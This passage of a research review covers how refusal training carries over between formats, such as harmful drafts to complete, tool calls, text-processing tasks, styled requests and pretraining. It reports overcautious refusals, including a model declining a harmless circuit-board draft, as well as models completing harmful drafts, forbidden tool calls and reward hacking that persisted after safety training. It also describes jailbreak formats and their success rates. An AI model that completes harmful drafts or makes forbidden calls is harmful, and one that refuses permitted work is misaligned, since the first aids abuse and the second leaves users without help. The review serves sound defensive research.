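| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 27.00% | 2.75% | 24.25% | 84.25% | 88.75% | 11.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 37.75% | 12.75% | 26.00% | 96.25% | 94.75% | 58.75% |

Mistral is the extreme case. After training on direct requests, its average harm score on them was 1.00, the lowest possible, so it refused or harmlessly answered almost all 400. But it still gave full instructions when completing 359 of the 400 harmful drafts, 18 more than before training. Its conditioned divergence from requests to drafts was therefore about 90%.

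Training on drafts produced nearly the reverse. Mistral's average harm score fell to 1.00 on drafts, but only from 4.03 to 3.65 on direct requests. With 27% of answers scoring 5, an average of 3.65 means that the model refused at most 21% of the direct requests. It had learned to refuse harmful drafts almost perfectly, but it still gave at least partly harmful answers to most direct requests on the same kinds of subject.

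Request training generally failed on drafts, but Llama was an exception. Its attack success rate on drafts fell by 21 points, and its average harm score fell from 4.29 to 3.46. These figures imply that refusals and harmless answers rose from 13–17% of drafts to about 32–38%, so Llama began to refuse drafts even though this training included no harmful ones. Its earlier safety training may have made this easier, but the experiment can't test that.

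Averaged over the five models, training on drafts lowered the jailbreak success rate on direct requests by 10.5 points, while training on direct requests lowered the rate on drafts by 2.8 points. The second drop came entirely from Llama. Averaged over the other four models, the rate on drafts rose slightly.

Kim and colleagues conclude that training on harmful requests does not teach models to detect hidden intent in collaborative work. However, the drafts in HarDBench are openly harmful, with little hidden intent to detect. The model may instead have learned to respond to format. The paper says in one place that harmful requests replaced the harmful drafts in the training data, and in another that the data contained only harmful requests. If the harmless drafts stayed in, the model was trained to refuse every short question and help with every draft. It could then get every example right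 from the format alone, without considering harm.

In the draft version, by contrast, harmful and harmless examples have the same format and differ only in content. This might explain why draft training carried over to direct requests in all five models. A fairer comparison would be to train models only on harmful and harmless questions, then test them on drafts.

The very low rates on drafts also need some caution because, although the test drafts were new, their editing instructions came from the same templates as the training examples. Kim and colleagues didn't test reworded editing instructions, so drafts with those might succeed more often. They did reword a set of direct requests, and the draft-trained models again gave fewer fully harmful answers: 5% instead of 17% for Llama, 33% instead of 42% for Mistral and 23% instead of 33% for Qwen.

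#### Training on the model's own answers

Qwen still gave full instructions for half of the drafts after KTO training on drafts. Reinforcement learning with the same material reduced the rate to 16.75%. This method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write eight answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score better than the rest of the group. The score came from a search for typical refusal words, with +1 for refusing a harmful draft or helping with a harmless one and −1 for the opposite.

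GRPO also lowered Qwen's rate on direct requests to 11.25%, compared with 19.5% under KTO. This may be because GRPO corrects answers the model itself is likely to give, while KTO used completions by GPT-4o. But the GRPO runs also used a higher learning rate and went through the data twice instead of once, so the method may not explain the whole difference. For Llama, GRPO did slightly better than KTO on drafts and worse on direct requests. Kim and colleagues did not use GRPO to train on requests, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning carries over better from chat to drafts.

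### What harmless drafts prevent

To find out what the harmless drafts contribute, Kim and colleagues also trained some models on harmful drafts alone and measured their usefulness on four long-form writing benchmarks. After KTO training on only harmful drafts, Mistral still refused every harmful draft, but its average usefulness fell by 23.86%, whereas it rose by 4.02% when the training included harmless drafts. In one example, the Mistral model trained without harmless drafts refused to finish a draft about an educational circuit-board kit.

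For Qwen trained with GRPO, leaving out the harmless drafts lowered average usefulness by 474.2%. A fall of more than 100% is possible because two of the four benchmarks convert their scores to scales that include negative numbers. HelloBench, for example, turns an original score $S$ between 0 and 1 into

$$B = 400(S-0.75),$$

which runs from −300 to 100. Qwen's converted score fell from 11.58 to −195.30. Dividing that drop of 206.88 by the starting value of 11.58 gives a change of −1,787%, which dominates the average over the four benchmarks. On the original scale, the score fell from about 0.78 to 0.26, a loss of two thirds. The damage is severe, but the percentage mostly reflects a starting value close to zero.

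Small starting values can also exaggerate percentage gains. Mistral's overall gain of 4.02% includes a 17% gain on HelloBench, where the original score rose only from about 0.67 to 0.68. It is safer to conclude that training with harmless drafts preserved Mistral's writing ability than that it improved it.

Including harmless drafts in training didn't always make the models less safe. With KTO, Qwen's attack success rate on harmful drafts was 49.75% when training included harmless drafts and 68.75% when it didn't, and the larger DeepSeek model showed a similar difference. The harmless drafts may have helped by providing a contrast with the harmful ones, or by making training longer, since each run went through all its examples once.

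A draft-trained model that scores well on ordinary writing might still refuse harmless drafts on dangerous subjects, such as a chemistry safety sheet or a museum text about firearms. A recipe and a weapons manual differ in subject as well as in harm, so the model could have learned to refuse based on subject. Testing for this would require including such harmless drafts in the evaluation.

Kim and colleagues also tried placing a short reminder to behave responsibly around each prompt, without any training. For Llama, the reminder lowered the attack success rate on harmful drafts from 80.5% to 2.75%, but it also lowered the model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' tasks, from about 6.5 to 2.9 out of 10. For Mistral, it left the attack success rate almost unchanged at 81%.

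### From written refusals to tool calls

*Before Retrieval Begins* gives evidence that training on plain text can carry over. After the small text-only refusal training described earlier, three models called a web-page tool much less often for harmful requests. The table shows the share of 296 harmful requests that led to a tool call, and how often the trained models still used the tool for harmless summaries.

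| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three models reduced their harmful calls by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points and kept nearly all of their harmless ones. The smaller Llama lost about a fifth of its harmless calls, so part of its improvement may come from using the tool less in general. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool entirely. Qwen got stuck repeating the tokens that begin a tool call, so its 99% probably reflects broken output rather than compliance.

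The researchers treat the study as a pilot, with one training run per model, and excluded the four problematic runs from their evidence of transfer. Excluding them is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether transfer can happen, but a developer using this recipe would have gotten a clearly usable result in only three of seven cases.

The pattern fits the researchers' measurements inside the models. Before this training, strengthening the text-refusal direction lowered harmful tool calls most in Mistral Nemo, less in Hermes and least in Llama 3.1, the same order as the reductions from training. In Qwen, it raised them. Text refusals may therefore carry over best in models where refusing in words and declining to call a tool already use many of the same internal mechanisms. Four models are too few to establish this, especially since one of them broke.

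#### Why tools and drafts might differ

A user who asks for something harmful and supplies a web address is still making a short, explicit request, much like those in the training set. A harmful draft looks very different, and the user who submits it for editing asks for a completed text. Carry-over may depend on how much of the original request remains in the new format.

The training also differed. None of the harmless examples in *Before Retrieval Begins* involved a tool, so the models had no chance to learn to comply whenever a tool was present. HarDBench's request-trained models may have learned to comply whenever a draft was present. *Before Retrieval Begins* also used a learning rate 40 times as high as that of HarDBench's KTO runs and went through its data three times. Stronger training could explain both the greater carry-over and the broken models.

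The fine-tuning results count only tool calls, so they leave out any harmful answers that a model wrote without opening the page. The tool only reads a page, so it is unknown whether the same training would stop a model from sending an email or making a payment. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking gives further reason for doubt, because misbehaviour in agentic tasks persisted after safety training on ordinary chat prompts.

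### Refusal examples for text tasks

The 2024 study *Cross-Task Defense* tested whether refusal training carries over among five tasks that involve processing a harmful document. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 harmless instructions and varying numbers of refusals for a single task, then tested it on the other four. The table shows how often the model still processed harmful documents in those four tasks.

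| Task used for the refusals | 10 refusals | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 93.5% | 55.3% | 38.0% | 46.3% |
| Judging sentiment | 94.3% | 73.3% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
| Translating | 93.0% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Correcting capital letters | 93.8% | 70.8% | 59.5% | 65.3% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 97.3% | 59.3% | 62.3% | 59.0% |

Training on refusals for any one task carried over to the others, and with 100 or more examples, summarising gave the best results. The researchers say this is because earlier safety training had protected summarising the least. For most tasks, the model did worse with 2,000 examples than with 500.

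The gains may be smaller than they look, because the 20,000 harmless instructions had probably removed much of Llama 2's original caution and the extra refusals restored some of it. In Fu and colleagues' 2023 study, the released model had summarised about a third of similar documents and translated a tenth. After training on the harmless instructions and only ten refusals, it processed over 90%.

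After training on 2,000 refusals to summarise, Llama 1 processed as few as 22% of harmful documents in the other tasks. But it also summarised only 28 of 100 ordinary news articles, so most of the apparent carry-over may be a tendency to refuse harmful and harmless documents alike. Llama 2 summarised 98 of the articles after the same training, so its results are much more convincing.

Training on a mixture of refusals from all five tasks worked better for the hardest task, correcting capital letters. After training on 500 refusals for that task alone, Llama 2 still carried it out on 75% of harmful documents. When each task supplied a fifth of the refusals, the rate fell to 30%. The share of harmless documents it summarised dropped modestly, from 93% to 87%. This suggests that variety in the format of refusal examples can matter more than the number in any one format.

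All five tasks rework or classify text the user already has, and none requires a model to finish a dangerous procedure. Many of the refusals this training rewards would be mistakes under OpenAI's transformation rule. The method is more useful as evidence of how refusal spreads between tasks than as a guide to how a translation assistant should behave.

### Matching safety examples to the style

When a company fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents, the training may weaken refusal most for harmful requests in the style of those documents. Xiao and colleagues designed SafeStyle to prevent this by adding 50 safety examples, reworded to match the style of the company's data. If the data contained 10,000 requests for legal documents, the 50 examples would be harmful requests for legal documents, each paired with a refusal.

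The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary safety examples or with matched ones. The tests used harmful requests in the same style as the training data.

| Style | Ordinary safety examples | Matched safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| List | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +9.6 | −8.6 |
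| Shakespearean English | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matched safety examples prevented any increase in jailbreak success in all six styles. For lists, they did barely better than ordinary safety examples, but for poems, success rose substantially with ordinary examples and fell slightly with matched ones. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5 3B and legal documents, where success rose by 44.5 points with ordinary examples and fell by 6.4 with matched ones. Matching mattered less for real collections of mixed instructions. On one of these, Dolly, Llama's rate fell by 3.7 points with ordinary examples and 4.5 with matched ones. The difference was presumably small because the data had no single dominant style.

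Another defence in the comparison limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer, because Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on them. It kept Qwen's rise for legal documents to 2.3 points, but the model also learned the style less well. Its win rate against reference answers rose by 11 points, compared with 30 points under SafeStyle. Models trained with more than 50 added matched examples are likewise safer but learn less of the style.

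Nearly all of this evidence concerns styles that the safety examples covered. Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle also kept models safe in styles absent from the training data, but every test was a chat instruction. Asking a model to write a legal document from scratch is still a direct request, so the result cannot show whether 50 examples would protect a model that edits a user's contract or completes a file of code.

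### Teaching a policy and grading the answer

The methods described so far teach refusal by example. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy and how to reason about it before answering. During training, OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a request and has a model consult it, and a second model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so the model has to recall the policy from memory.

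A written rule about dangerous instructions applies equally to a question, a draft and a code file, so this method is more likely to carry over than training on refusals to short questions. OpenAI reports that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks, reduced over-refusal and improved performance on inputs unlike those in training (out-of-distribution generalisation). OpenAI does not specify in its published summary whether these inputs included drafts or tool calls. Better overall generalisation is encouraging, but a model could still be much easier to jailbreak in one format.

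Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, builds on this method. In its first stage, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a limited answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The reinforcement-learning stage then uses the combined reward for safety and helpfulness described earlier.

In a test by Yuan and colleagues, human reviewers compared a model whose safety training used this method with an otherwise identical model given ordinary refusal training. They rated 90% of the first model's answers safe, against 87% of the second's, and found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its share of clearly unsafe answers was also a third lower. The reviewers used their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy, so the gains don't depend entirely on OpenAI's idea of safety.

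In the automated evaluation, the new model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. This matters for co-authoring because HarDBench's drafts mostly belong in this category. The test prompts probably included some editing tasks, but the results are broken down by intent and subject, not by format.

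In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether safe completion still works after much smaller changes. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. In some tasks the model has to improve an existing method or draft, and in others it has to translate, summarise or reformat supplied text. They also wrote four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt and checked whether the answers stayed safe.

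Across 20 models, the answers to all five wordings were safe in only 53% of the sets and unsafe in 21%. In 25%, the result depended on the wording. If a paraphrase can change the outcome this often, some of the difference between any two formats will come from wording alone.

Leaving out procedural detail did not reliably make answers safe. A judge model rated 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous prompts unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. This suggests that, when asked to finish a harmful draft, a model would do better to offer a safety guide on the same subject than to finish the draft in vague terms.

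GPT-5.4 scored highest for usefulness when unsafe answers counted as zero. But when Uppaal and colleagues showed it prompts it had answered unsafely and asked how one should respond, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. They consider this consistent with safe-completion training, since the model could apply the rule when asked about it but did not always follow it while writing. They cannot attribute the pattern to that training because they did not compare GPT-5.4 with a copy trained differently. GPT-5.2 was similarly inconsistent with tools when it made forbidden calls and then declined to share the results.

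OpenAI has also tried reinforcement learning on broadly beneficial traits instead of particular refusals. It reports on its alignment blog that the trained models improved on seemingly unrelated behaviours and were harder to steer towards harm with adversarial prompts or fine-tuning. Protection in unforeseen formats would require this kind of generalisation. The result makes carry-over more plausible but doesn't measure it, because resisting hostile prompts is different from refusing an undisguised request that arrives as a file to edit.

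### Safety during pretraining

Models learn to continue documents, code and dialogue before they learn to be assistants, so pretraining is a natural place to teach safety in many formats. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored for harmfulness and partly rewritten.

The researchers used four kinds of material. They rewrote harmful passages as educational texts that explained the dangers, and they also turned the worst passages into dialogues in which one speaker refused a request. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations to make the refusals less dependent on a chat layout. They also turned the dialogues into articles that covered the same moral lessons without any conversation. The fourth kind was harmful text with a warning marker inserted, so that the model would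 learn to distinguish it from other text.

Maini and colleagues tested two models before any chat training, using harmful requests rewritten as texts to continue. Attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the model with ordinary pretraining and 11% of the time on the one with safety pretraining. This is direct evidence that safety can hold in a format without a user or an assistant. After both models had been trained to follow instructions and refuse in chat, the attack success rates were near zero and almost identical, so a chat test alone would have missed the difference.

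The difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. Success rose to 38.8% for the ordinary model, but only to 8.4% for the best safety-pretrained version. They also built up the training material in steps to see which parts mattered:

| Pretraining material | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
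| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text from the training data was worse than leaving it in, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise what it should avoid. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but they report a larger drop in the rate of harmful responses for refusal dialogues (8.5 points) than for moral education (5.1 points). The order in which the ingredients were added may matter, since each new one had less harm left to prevent. Adding warning markers during pretraining reduced the rate to about 8%, while adding them only in later training left it at about 30%.

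It is unclear whether the training increases over-refusal. On 300 harmless requests that looked suspicious, the researchers found no loss of helpfulness and possibly a gain, although their introduction mentions a modest loss. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a small model may fail to continue a harmful text partly because it knows too little. The tests covered plain continuation and chat, but not harmful drafts with editing instructions, where the demand for a finished text is strongest.
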